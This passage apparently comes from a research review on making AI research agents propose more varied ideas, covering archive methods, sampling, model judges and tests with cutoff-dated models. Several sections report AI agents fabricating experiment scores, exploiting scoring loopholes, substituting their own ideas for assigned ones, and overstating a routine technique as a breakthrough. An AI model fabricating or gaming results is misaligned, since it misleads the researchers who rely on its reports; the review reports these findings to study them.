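A researcher's profile can give an agent interests that the model didn't choose. Xu and colleagues built profiles of 95 AI researchers from their biographies and up to 15 papers each. The detailed version of each profile described the researcher's past work, the tools and datasets they had made, and the problems their work left open. A model then suggested projects for each person. The table shows the average similarity between a suggestion and its nearest neighbour, where lower is better.

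| Profile | Suggestions per researcher | How the system chose one | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography and paper titles | 1 | No choice | 0.704 |
| Detailed | 1 | No choice | 0.706 |
| Detailed | 5 | Best fit for the researcher | 0.663 |
| Detailed | 5 | Best fit, with a penalty for similarity | 0.608 |

More detailed profiles made the suggestions fit their recipients slightly better but didn't make them more varied. Nearly all the extra variety came from writing several suggestions and choosing among them. Xu and colleagues didn't test suggestions written without a profile, so even the short biographies may have helped.

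The last method scores each suggestion as its fit minus 0.2 times its similarity to the closest suggestion already chosen. A suggestion with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.62. Another with a fit of 0.76 and a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.66, so it ranks higher despite its slightly lower fit.

The suggestions were more alike when a stronger model wrote them. When the system simply chose the best fit, their similarity was 0.689 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.663 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Upgrading the model may therefore not reduce crowding.

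Xu and colleagues had to match projects to people's skills. Research agents don't have careers to consider, so an organisation could give each one a different researcher's profile, including some from distant fields. Real profiles are better than personas invented by a model in one respect: they contain facts and unfinished problems that the model might not have generated.

Unfamiliar papers could work in a similar way. Agents that search for papers themselves are likely to use similar queries and find the same ones. Someone can instead draw papers at random from a database and give each agent different ones. Models tend to produce output that resembles the examples in their prompts, which is a problem when every agent reads the same papers but could be useful when each reads something different.

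The papers should probably differ in the questions they ask as well as in their methods, because Tang and Yang's agents mostly added methods to the papers they received and rarely asked new questions. Researchers can check whether the papers have any effect by swapping them between agents and repeating the run in new sessions. If an agent proposes the same project whichever papers it receives, the papers aren't adding much variety.

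Data can also lead an agent to an idea it wouldn't have had otherwise. In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (Juneja, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the agent must examine the data, the existing code and the scoring method before proposing anything. One task is to detect ink using only a handful of labelled samples but a huge amount of unlabelled data. An agent that notices this may pre-train a model on the unlabelled data.

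This kind of inspection can improve proposals without making them more varied, because copies of a model that look at the same data will often notice the same thing. For their proposals to differ, each agent needs different data or a different unexplained result from an earlier experiment. An unexplained result is especially useful if it contradicts what the model expected, since the copies' shared prior alone probably wouldn't have suggested the follow-up. Someone should first repeat the experiment, in case a bug caused the surprise.

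### Sampling what the model already contains

Verbalized sampling is meant to get more variety out of the model itself. Juneja and colleagues use it because their agent, when asked for one new hypothesis, usually suggests a small change to the learning rate. They have the agent list several hypotheses with a probability for each. A separate program then draws one, because the model tends to pick the first item when it draws from its own list. Later in the search, the system prompts the model for hypotheses with low probabilities.

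The Averroes procedure is closely related, since the model again writes the list of options and their weights, and only the draw comes from outside. It differs mainly because its weights represent how much promising work an option contains and because it repeats the draw at narrower levels. Human starting points, profiles, papers and data bring in more from outside the model because they add material to the prompt that the model didn't write.

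Verbalized sampling is still worth trying because it needs no extra people, models or data. But asking for unlikely ideas can lead the agents to converge on the same unlikely ideas. If every agent lists the same two unlikely hypotheses with equal probabilities and picks one at random, about half the agents will work on each.

Juneja and colleagues' system outperformed the leading alternatives on 16 of 22 machine learning tasks, with an average relative improvement of 15.3%. It also differed from them in how it selected earlier work to build on and what it kept in memory, so the comparison doesn't show how much verbalized sampling contributed. The scores measure the best solution found, not the range of ideas.

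Outside variation can disappear when an agent carries out its project. In Juneja and colleagues' system, a second model writes the code, and it substituted its own ideas when it wasn't instructed to implement the hypothesis exactly. An agent that draws an unusual project could likewise turn it back into a familiar one. An organisation should therefore compare each finished experiment with the original assignment and recount the directions after the work is done.

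## Results of running archive methods on research tasks

Comparing finished experiments is also the best way to test whether archive methods widen a search. *Heuresis* (2026) describes the most direct test so far. Agents proposed and carried out ideas in language model pre-training, reinforcement learning in which a system learns from its own current behaviour, and unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. They produced 3,222 scored runs across the three areas.

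The project compared six search strategies: a greedy baseline, two archive methods (MAP-Elites and Go-Explore), an island method, and two methods that rewarded departures from earlier work. Of the last two, one used curiosity and the other used OMNI's approach of asking a model what is interesting.

None of the ideas was rated "Original", and only a few were different enough from earlier work to be rated "Minor Similarity". Only one of those reached a top ten by quality, and none scored close to the best ideas, which were known recipes. *Heuresis* concludes that the strategies can steer ideas towards quality, diversity or novelty but don't expand the quality-novelty frontier.

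### Moving along the frontier and beyond it

The frontier consists of the ideas that no other idea matches or beats on both quality and novelty. The table shows made-up results from a greedy search and a novelty-seeking search, plus an idea that neither has found.

| Idea | Found by | Novelty | Quality | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Greedy search | 1 | 9 | On the frontier |
| B | Greedy search | 3 | 7 | On the frontier |
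| C | Greedy search | 2 | 6 | Behind B |
| D | Novelty-seeking search | 6 | 4 | On the frontier |
| E | Novelty-seeking search | 8 | 2 | On the frontier |
| F | Novelty-seeking search | 7 | 1 | Behind E |
| G | Neither | 6 | 7 | Beyond the frontier |

Switching from the greedy search to the novelty-seeking one raises average novelty from 2 to 7 but lowers average quality from 7.3 to 2.3, which is a move along the frontier between quality and novelty. Idea G would push the frontier outwards, because it has the same quality as B and twice the novelty.

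Moving along the frontier can still reduce crowding, but if each step towards novelty lowers quality this much, most of the extra directions won't be worth testing.

The searches in *Heuresis* were short by the standards of evolutionary computation. The 3,222 runs covered six strategies in three areas, an average of 179 runs for each strategy in each area. On a grid of 50 cells, that is fewer than four runs per cell. Archives are supposed to help by preserving stepping stones, but 179 runs leave little time to build on them. The known recipes also had an advantage, because researchers have been tuning them for years. The result is good evidence that changing the search strategy doesn't quickly produce ideas that are both new and excellent, but weaker evidence about what a search ten or a hundred times longer would find.

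The project also confirmed fabricated scores in 40 of the 1,628 scored runs, or about 2.5%. At that rate, if fabrications are independent and evenly spread, a cell that receives 20 attempts has a 39% chance of receiving at least one fabrication. A fabricated score can hold a cell just as a judge's mistake can, so each new occupant needs an audit before it enters the archive.

### More cells, but not always more range

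Archive methods can find more varied solutions than plain sampling, at least when a computer can check the answers. *EliteReplay* compared MAP-Elites with repeated independent sampling on 1,000 database questions, giving each method 72,000 attempts. On the 547 questions for which both methods had at least two correct solutions, pairs of solutions from the MAP-Elites archive used different strategies 66.2% of the time, compared with 45.5% for independent samples. Part of this gap may come from selection, since MAP-Elites keeps solutions from different cells. Still, the number of filled cells rose from 1,132 after the initial sampling to 2,708 after eight rounds of mutation.

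Archive growth was less useful in *QD-Rec* (2026), which applies quality-diversity search to recommendations. The archive grew throughout the run, but the average distance between entries changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. This is probably because a language model admitted any entry it considered different from its nearest neighbours, so new entries filled gaps in a region the archive already covered. A count of distinct directions would show more clearly than average distance whether the later entries added anything.

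### Better proposals or a wider range

*IDEAgent* reports large gains from quality-diversity search on written research ideas. The system repeatedly repairs and refines each idea using feedback on several criteria. It keeps ideas distinct by comparing each new one with finished ideas, their earlier versions and rejected proposals.

The main measure of IDEAgent's performance is Yield, the size of the largest set of ideas that all pass a quality threshold and all differ from one another. If six ideas pass but four are versions of one project, Yield is 3. Across 32 topics in eight areas of computer science, IDEAgent's Yield was 3.89 times that of the best competing system. It also had a Yield above zero on eight times as many topics.

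With only 32 topics, that second figure means the competing system succeeded on at most four. The threshold was therefore hard to pass, so a modest gain in quality can multiply Yield. For example, if proposals average 6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 7.5, about 6.7% pass. If repairs raise the average to 7, 30.9% pass, which is 4.6 times as many, even though the proposals cover the same subjects. *IDEAgent* credits repair and refinement with making the ideas clearer and more rigorous, so much of the gain may come from those steps.

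These results are compatible with *Heuresis* because IDEAgent's ideas have to differ from one another, while the novelty ratings in *Heuresis* compare ideas with earlier work. Ten good proposals for ten well-known methods could have a Yield of 10 even if none were original. *IDEAgent* also scores proposals rather than finished experiments, and Si and colleagues found that ideas from a language model lost their advantage once researchers carried them out.

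If IDEAgent's final judge favors much the same qualities as the reviewers who guided the repairs, some of the gain will disappear when the proposals are run as experiments. Running equal numbers of proposals from IDEAgent and a simpler system, with the same budget for each experiment, would show how much of the gain remains.

### Many candidates, one principle

A search can also get stuck while appearing to produce plenty of variety. In *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined runs in which language models designed molecules, chose a few nodes to represent a whole network, or wrote fast code for graphics processors. They distinguish individual candidates from principles, the design ideas that families of candidates share. For example, dividing a calculation into parallel blocks is a principle, and programs with different block sizes are candidates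 that share it.

They counted a run as strong evidence of harmful narrowing if it met three conditions:

- Its best result was still far worse than a known reference solution.
- Its best candidates used only a few principles.
- Progress had nearly stopped with at least 30% of the budget left.

Of 161 runs, 55.3% met all three conditions, and 78.3% gave at least limited support for harmful narrowing. In the molecule runs with the four main models, the entropy-based effective number of core structures among the 50 best molecules fell from about 40 to between 1.2 and 2.6. A standard measure of chemical diversity remained moderate, at 0.46 to 0.59. For the processor code, the ten fastest programs in a run used just over one principle on average, though their text still differed considerably with three of the four models.

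Narrowing did no harm on easier problems. All 25 runs on a simple processor task finished in less than half the expert program's time, and 24 of them ended with no more than two principles. Narrowing alone is therefore not a good enough reason to force a search to spread out. A large gap to a known better solution is a much stronger reason.

The runs also suggest why novel ideas rarely catch up with known recipes. The search usually tried dozens more versions of a new principle if the first program using it was faster than the current best, but only a handful if it was slower, and often none if it was far slower. The expert's own principle almost always started out slower than the current best. Ran and colleagues caution that this pattern is an association, since weaker principles may also produce slower first programs. But if early scores do decide which principles get developed, the novel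 ideas in *Heuresis* may have fallen short partly because the search did so little work on them.

### When more variety or a good hint isn't enough

Ran and colleagues then tried the usual remedies on the molecule problem. The best known molecule scores 4.70.

| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Standard search | 4.03 |
| Some proposals written without using earlier candidates | 4.05 |
| Search of literature and databases | 4.11 |
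| Two models proposing together | 4.17 |
| Several models, one of them trained during the search | 4.29 |

A higher sampling temperature, which only three of the models supported, gave a score of 4.09. Of the 65 runs with added variety, only four scored above 4.6, and 73.8% still gave at least limited support for harmful narrowing.

Telling the models which principle lay behind the best molecules sometimes worked much better. When they got this hint 40% of the way through the budget, DeepSeek V4 Flash's score rose from 4.00 to 4.70 and Claude Sonnet 5's from 3.98 to 4.49, but GPT-5.4 and a Qwen model didn't improve. Giving the hint at the start helped GPT-5.4 a little and made Qwen slightly worse.

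On the processor tasks, vague advice worked better than specific advice. A warning at the start that the search might settle too early on one approach improved 28 of 48 runs and made programs about 17% faster on average. Naming the expert's approach improved 14 of 46 runs and made programs slower on average. Models could adopt the approach without being able to write a fast version of it.

Most of the systems in this study had no archive of principles, so the study doesn't show that MAP-Elites would fail. An archive with one cell per principle would stop the current leader from displacing the others, so the search would keep developing principles that started slowly. But as Ran and colleagues point out, an archive protects only niches that the search has already reached, and only along the archive's axes.

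The choice of axes also matters. PiEvo, a system that keeps an explicit list of principles, ended its molecule runs with an effective number of about 31 core structures. But in one run, 90.4% of the last 1,000 attempts followed a single strategy, building molecules around large rings. An archive sorted by core structure would still have looked diverse throughout. PiEvo revises its principles when results are unexpected, so a direction that fails predictably doesn't trigger a revision.

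### Deciding which ideas get the next experiments

In *AIM*, Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested the Agentic Idea Manager (AIM), which manages ideas separately from the code that implements them. AIM groups ideas into clusters and ranks both the clusters and the untested ideas within them. For each parallel agent, it then decides whether to explore or exploit when choosing a cluster, and again when choosing an idea, so it can send an agent to an unpromising idea in the best cluster. Unlike MAP-Elites, AIM does not reserve a place for each cluster.

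This helped, for example, on the task of choosing a training dataset. In the third round, the top-ranked idea in the leading cluster scored 0.119. Another idea from the same cluster, which AIM had ranked fifth of six, scored 0.377 and matched the best result so far.

All the systems in the comparison used Gemini 3.1 Pro. On five tasks about speeding up software, AIM averaged 67.0%, compared with 65.4% for ScientistOne, the next-best system. On five longer tasks, AIM averaged 55.8%, compared with 50.9%. These leads are fairly small and come from only three runs per task, but AIM also did well on most of the individual tasks.

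In a test on one software task, removing the clusters and rankings lowered AIM's score from 90.5% to 85.9%. Removing the auditor, which rejects invalid results and checks whether the code implements the idea, lowered it by 2.9 points, and removing the explicit choice between exploring and exploiting lowered it by only 1.3 points. An accurate record of what the agents have tried may therefore matter more than a sophisticated exploration rule.

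Choi and colleagues also work out when breadth helps. Suppose there are K possible directions, G of them are good, and a search tries C different ones. If the good directions are equally likely to be anywhere among the K, the chance of trying at least one is

$$P = 1 - \binom{K-G}{C} \bigg/ \binom{K}{C}$$

If five of 100 directions are good, trying ten gives a 42% chance of finding at least one good direction, and trying 30 gives an 84% chance. If half are good, trying three gives an 88% chance, and the rest of the budget is better used for refinement.

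This fits AIM's one large loss, on the dataset task, where it scored 61.8% and AdaEvolve, which repeatedly improves existing programs, scored 82.7%. Choi and colleagues suspect that the task mostly rewards tuning one recipe. Zou and colleagues likewise found that greedy search did best where gains were common.

The formula assumes that a single trial reveals a direction's full value. The slow starters that Ran and colleagues reported make this doubtful. K also includes only the directions that the system can consider, so the calculation omits ideas outside the shared model's range. AIM's tests measured only performance, so they don't show whether AIM moved the quality-novelty frontier.

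### One agent over ten weeks

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) follows a single agent through about 100 experiments on an unusual image-recognition network. The agent kept changes that raised accuracy and reverted the rest. Its first 42 experiments went through three stages.

| Experiments | Changes kept | Average gain per kept change (percentage points) |
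|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 | 5.71 |
| 7–13 | 5 | 0.32 |
| 14–42 | 6 | 0.17 |

The first change accounted for about 80% of the total improvement on this dataset. In the 29 experiments of the last stage, the agent kept proposing plausible new settings even though this kind of change had stopped improving the results.

The researchers then gave it access to the literature, let it change the code and told it to base its ideas on published work. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and the best accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. Because the researchers took all three steps together, the results don't show which one mattered most. The typical gain per successful experiment stayed small, so the new access affected the kind of ideas it tried more than how much each one helped.

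Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to the rule for keeping changes, which amounts to greedy search. Some caution seems to come from the model itself. After a bold idea failed, the agent made safe proposals for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold one. Late in the project, it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation on its current design.

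They suggest keeping several designs alive in parallel and requiring a completely new mechanism at fixed intervals. They haven't tested either idea, and their study consists of one run. Fork-and-flush offers some support for parallel copies, though it discards all but one of them after each round.

### How far these results apply

The central result of *Heuresis* depends on its novelty ratings, in which no idea counted as original. A judge that finds some resemblance to existing work in every idea could explain these ratings. Judges also often miss disguised copies, but that error makes ideas look more novel than they are, so it can't explain the ratings.

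Human reviews of other agents' work led to a similar conclusion. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) sorted 252 solutions to AI research tasks by type, and its researchers reviewed every candidate for the "novel approach" category by hand. Only three solutions (1.2%) kept that label, while 44% combined several established techniques. When agents departed from standard techniques, they were more likely to exploit a loophole in the scoring than to produce a valid new approach. The reviewers deliberately used a strict standard, so they may have excluded some modest innovations.

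The agents' own opinions cannot replace such a review. According to *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Code repeatedly treated a cosine learning-rate schedule, a long-established way to adjust the size of training steps, as a creative breakthrough.

Experts saw a similar limit in more open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on the research questions behind two papers. One author from each paper said the agents' hypotheses resembled what they had first tried themselves. That is respectable for a first attempt, but the agents committed too quickly to unpromising approaches, even though the researchers required a minimum period of early exploration.

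Most of these studies used models that are weaker than the newest ones, and newer models may produce original ideas more often. But Ran and colleagues found narrowing in the molecule runs with all four of their main models. A stronger model could also push the frontier outwards by improving every strategy's results. To credit an archive with that movement, researchers would have to show that it got further than a greedy search with the same model and budget.

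It's hard to say how far the results apply outside machine learning. The three areas in *Heuresis* have automatic scores, many published ideas and heavily tuned standard methods, all of which make it hard for a new idea to look both original and competitive. In a field with fewer papers and weaker standard methods, the same search might find more such ideas. But experiments there are often slower and harder to score, so the archive would get fewer attempts and depend more on a judge. Ran and colleagues' molecule and network results show that narrowing also occurs outside machine learning, but they cover only problems where a computer can score each candidate.

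## Reaching directions the shared model rarely proposes

The searches in *Heuresis* may have been too short to produce an original idea, but a longer search might not have helped either. An archive can only store what the model writes. If the model hardly ever writes about an approach that few people pursue, a diversity objective can spread the agents evenly over the familiar approaches and still leave that one out. The best counterargument is that an archive gives the model existing ideas to build on, so a series of small changes may lead to an idea that it would almost never write from scratch.

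### Exploring a space of ideas and changing it

Margaret Boden's *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) distinguishes exploring a conceptual space from transforming it. A conceptual space is an accepted style of thinking, such as a theory of molecules, with mostly unstated rules about which ideas are possible. Exploration finds new ideas that obey the rules, while transformation changes or drops a rule, which makes new kinds of idea possible. In Boden's example, benzene couldn't be a ring under the rule that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms. Kekulé dropped that rule when he proposed a ring, which opened up the field of aromatic chemistry.

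Suppose an archive had sorted molecules by the length of their chain of atoms and by the other atoms attached to it. Dividing the archive into finer cells would have produced only more kinds of chain. An "other" category could have held a ring, but nothing in the search would have led anyone to propose one.

The BACON family of programs, which Boden describes, had a similar limit. From the 1970s on, these programs rediscovered laws such as Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from earlier scientists' data. They looked for mathematical relationships because people had programmed them to. In Boden's view, the real breakthrough was asking whether mathematics describes the physical world at all, and the programs were "spoon-fed with the relevant questions". Shahhosseini and colleagues likewise conclude that current methods of generating ideas with language models mostly combine or explore existing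 ideas, while transformation remains hard to achieve.

People miss ideas too. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford (2015) argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories fundamentally different from their own, even when the available evidence already supported those theories reasonably well. He infers that today's best theories probably also have such unconceived alternatives.

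Stanford's critics reply that a large, well-connected community can think of alternatives that no individual would. He answers that modern science is bigger but less free. The gentleman amateurs of earlier centuries were each constrained in their own way, while professional scientists all depend on their colleagues' approval. The problem is much worse for a population of research agents, because a thousand copies of one model are a large community with the same blind spots.

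Most directions that a language model neglects are improbable rather than impossible, despite what the benzene example suggests. Ordinary language can describe a ring as easily as a string. Similarly, models can easily write null hypotheses but hardly ever do. Boden sees no clear line between exploration and transformation, since even a trivial change of rule allows something that wasn't possible before. She also points out that biological evolution produced radically new bodies through many small changes. Reaching a neglected direction therefore depends largely on whether small changes lead to it and whether the search keeps them.

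### Reaching an improbable idea in steps

Suppose the model has a one-in-a-million chance of proposing a certain idea directly. On average, it would take a million attempts. Now suppose the idea is also three steps from something in the archive, and each step has a one-in-a-hundred chance once the previous one is in place. The expected number of attempts is

$$\frac{1}{0.01} + \frac{1}{0.01} + \frac{1}{0.01} = 300$$

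A direct attempt has to get all three steps right at once, so its chance of success is 0.01³, or one in a million. The archive saves each successful step, so the search doesn't have to repeat it. After 300 attempts, the stepwise search has a 58% chance of having found the idea, compared with 0.03% for direct attempts.

This calculation assumes that the search always builds on the newest stepping stone, but MAP-Elites has no way to identify it. If it picks among 20 filled cells at random, each step takes an average of 2,000 attempts, and the whole path takes 6,000. A search limited to 1,000 proposals would have only about a 1.4% chance of reaching the idea. Stepping stones can therefore make a large difference, but mainly in searches far longer than researchers have run on research tasks.

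The one-in-100 chance of each step is also an assumption. As the proposals become stranger, the model may become less likely to produce the next step, or it may turn them back into familiar ones. If the chances of the three steps were one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, the path would take 11,100 attempts on average, even if the search always picked the right parent.

The size of each change also matters. Boden describes two artists' programs that show this. Karl Sims's program evolves images by changing the small programs that draw them, and sometimes puts one whole program inside another. The results can look nothing like their parents, but no style lasts long enough for anyone to explore it. William Latham's program allows only small changes, such as a different number in a formula. It produced images that he couldn't have imagined, but they all kept his style. Boden suggests that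 a program could make large changes very rarely. In a research archive, agents could mostly revise single proposals and occasionally merge two unrelated ones, then spend many attempts developing the merged proposal.

### When the judge rejects a stepping stone

A stepping stone may be a poor proposal in itself, but it is useful only if it passes the judge and then keeps its cell. The table shows how the judge's errors affect the three-step path if the search always builds on the newest stepping stone.

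| What the judge does | Expected attempts |
|---|---|
| Keeps both intermediate ideas and the final one | 300 |
| Keeps each of the three 10% of the time, at random | 3,000 |
| Always rejects one of the intermediate ideas | 10,100 |
| Always rejects both intermediate ideas | 1,000,000 |

When the judge always rejects one intermediate idea, the search has to take two steps in a single attempt, which succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. Random errors by the judge only slow the search, but consistent ones can remove the archive's whole advantage. A judge with the same prior as the agents is likely to make consistent errors, because if it rates an approach implausible once, it will probably do so every time.

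Human reviewers have a similar bias. Stanford cites an experiment in which reviewers rated fictitious studies of conventional treatments above those of unorthodox treatments, although the evidence was equally strong. The US National Science Foundation has tried to encourage bolder research by asking reviewers to comment on whether each proposal is potentially transformative. Stanford sees little reason to expect reviewers to set aside their preference for orthodox theories when they still have to pick the best proposals. Telling a model judge to value originality may not work much better.

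Selecting by real experiments can reward results the judge would not expect. Boden recounts an accidental example from the University of Sussex, where a team used an evolutionary algorithm to evolve oscillators in physical circuits. The final circuit turned out to be a primitive radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. The team hadn't considered that circuit boards can act as aerials. A simulation that left out radio waves could not have produced this result, because, as *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) puts it, "A fixed representation cannot express a variable it omits."

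But the receiver also exploited a loophole by passing a test meant for oscillators. It depended on accidents such as a soldering iron plugged in nearby, and might not have worked in another room. An auditor that automatically discards such results would protect the archive's scores but lose the discovery. A better policy is to remove the score and keep the result for someone to examine.

### Proofs that went against expert opinion

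Models can reach results that contradict what experts believe. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid is close to the best arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof.

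In November, OpenAI released a partly machine-checked proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, which means that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had already explained the faster method in October. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that an exponent of 2 would have let computers multiply matrices almost as fast as they can write down the entries.

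These results are strong evidence that a model can follow an argument to a conclusion that experts didn't expect. They are much weaker evidence that models can choose neglected directions, because people had posed both problems decades earlier. The answers also weren't unconceived alternatives in Stanford's sense, because stating a conjecture makes it possible to ask whether it is false.

Other AI successes also began with problems that people suggested. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, AI's greatest mathematical successes have been answers to problems that Erdős posed. Claude Fable 5 helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial map can undo another. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that a person had suggested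 that problem too.

Stepping stones are also unusually likely to survive in mathematics, because a correct proof is accepted however strange its intermediate steps look, whereas a strange research proposal may never be tested. The proofs could still open new directions if mathematicians go on to use concepts from them elsewhere. To test whether agents can choose directions in mathematics, someone would have to let them pose the problems as well and see which ones mathematicians find worth pursuing.

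### Reinventing forgotten algorithms

One way to test whether a model can reach an idea by itself is to make it unlearn the idea first. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, did this with 20 well-known algorithms and three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they trained a model to stop giving information about it, then gave the model a programming problem that required an equally efficient method. The model could run code and revise its answer. Each model had 128 trials per algorithm at each of three levels of help.

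Nine of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model without hints. One of the nine was Strassen's method, the 1969 algorithm that began the search for faster matrix multiplication. With a general hint about the approach, five of the nine were recovered by at least one model. With step-by-step hints, all nine were, and one model succeeded with Strassen's method in 88% of trials.

The effect of the hints supports the idea that a suitable starting point can help a model reach an idea it otherwise couldn't. But Zhao and colleagues knew the target algorithms when they wrote the hints, while a search that uses an archive has to find its stepping stones without knowing the target. They also tested feedback from a copy of the same model, which explained what was wrong with each failed attempt. The feedback kept the models working for longer and raised their success rates, but it didn't lead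 them to any further algorithms. This is a bad sign for an archive in which one model both writes and judges all the proposals.

Unlearning may leave traces of an algorithm, which would make the models look more inventive than they are. It may also damage related skills, which would make them look less inventive, although the success with detailed hints suggests that most of those skills survived. And 128 trials are too few to rule out a rare success, since an idea with a 1% chance per trial would still have a 28% chance of never appearing.

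The models were also small, so their failures are weak evidence of what the strongest models could reinvent. An organisation would learn more from comparing independent attempts with an archive that used the same model and number of trials. Zhao and colleagues told the models which problem to solve, so even with that change the test would measure problem-solving more than the choice of direction.

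### Models whose knowledge ends in the past

Training a model only on old texts avoids the need to make it forget later ones. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a model of about 7 billion parameters whose knowledge ends in 1913. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English texts from before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as the helicopter that Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

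Levine and colleagues report no result for that test, but they ran a simpler one. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text some example Python programs and asked for new ones. The models solved only a few problems, all with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie turned a cipher's encoding program into a decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests that the model could work out how to reverse a procedure, which is much less than proposing a new paradigm.

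To test whether archives widen a search, researchers could give such a model a scientific problem from just before a known paradigm change. One group of agents would write independent proposals and another would use an archive, with equal budgets. If only the archive group reached the later paradigm, and did so repeatedly, that would be good evidence that the archive widened the search.

Later knowledge could easily spoil the test. Talkie has information about Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations because some later text got past the filters. Telling a modern model to behave as if it were 1911 is even less safe, since *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. The judge also needs the same cutoff date as the agents, because a modern judge could recognise the first steps towards relativity and reward them.

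A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the old model might be too weak. Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design on modern text, and this model could serve as a check. If the modern model can't work with general relativity even after training on text about it, the old model's failure to discover the theory would be weak evidence about archives.

The same models could be tested on research programmes that scientists abandoned and later revived. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. The training data of a model with talkie's cutoff could include both sides of the argument. Researchers could check whether its agents propose new ways to test the theory and whether the judge keeps those proposals. The test should also include ideas that were rightly abandoned, so that a system can't pass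 by reviving every abandoned idea. One example is N-rays, a supposed form of radiation that a French physicist reported in 1903 and others couldn't reproduce.

Comparing papers from before and after a modern model's cutoff is easier, though less informative. *InquiTree* (2026) tests agents on research steps drawn from 30 papers, and all but one of the models did worse on papers published after their cutoff. Some of the gap may come from models remembering the earlier papers, but the later papers may also be harder. The result suggests that scores on familiar science overstate how well agents handle new work, but it doesn't show which directions they would choose.

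### Counting new directions as the sample grows

An organisation can run another test on its own agents without changing the model. It collects many independent proposals, sorts them into directions and checks how often a new direction still appears. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next proposal will open one:

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

The chance that the next proposal takes a new direction is about f₁/n, where n is the number of proposals so far and f₁ is the number of directions that appear exactly once among them. If 100,000 proposals contain 200 such directions, the chance is about 0.2%, so another 1,000 independent proposals would include about two in new directions.

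The formula doesn't apply directly to an archive, because each proposal depends on earlier ones. But the organisation can run the archive for 1,000 proposals and check which of its directions appear in the large independent sample. If 15 good proposals belong to directions missing from the sample, rather than the expected two, the archive has probably reached ideas that the model rarely proposes directly. If nearly all its directions are already in the sample, the archive has mostly found ideas that the model already proposes directly, although it may have needed far fewer attempts.

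Even a huge sample can't prove that the model would never propose a direction. If a direction is missing from n independent proposals, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n, or three in 100,000 here (with 95% confidence). The organisation also has to exclude nonsense and reworded ideas, which would otherwise count as new directions. Si, Yang and Hashimoto partly ran this test when they counted non-duplicate ideas. New ideas clearly became scarce, but the similarity threshold they used may have merged some distinct ideas, and they didn't compare the result with an archive's.

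Applying the same estimate to training data suggests a way to widen the prior itself. Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models to name a material from its chemical elements, desired properties and some information about its structure. They tested the models on materials added to a database after the training data was collected, and counted an answer as a discovery if it gave the exact formula.

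They varied how many training examples had a combination of elements that appeared only once. Models made more discoveries when there were more of these examples, and the same was true in a task about editing DNA. In the materials task, the pattern held even when the number of different combinations stayed fixed, so the variety of the training data doesn't fully explain it. Their explanation is that one-off examples indicate how much the data leaves out, and that a well-calibrated model gives a matching share of its probability to things it hasn't seen.

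Some of those unseen things are false. When the test materials came from the same database snapshot as the training data, wrong answers increased along with discoveries. If a plausible new candidate has a probability γ of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to false candidates is

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ at 10%, the model produces nine false candidates for every discovery, so widening the prior also requires a better judge or more experiments.

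An organisation could try this by fine-tuning some of its agents on neglected literature that covers many subjects once instead of a few subjects repeatedly. It should avoid repeating the texts many times, because the benefit of one-off examples disappeared when Uzunoglu and colleagues repeated the second stage of training three or five times. It's uncertain how far the result extends to choosing research directions, since the researchers specified the elements and properties and the model only had to find the material. The texts probably also need to include the organisation's own field, because a model trained only on the DNA task did badly on materials, however many one-off examples it had seen.
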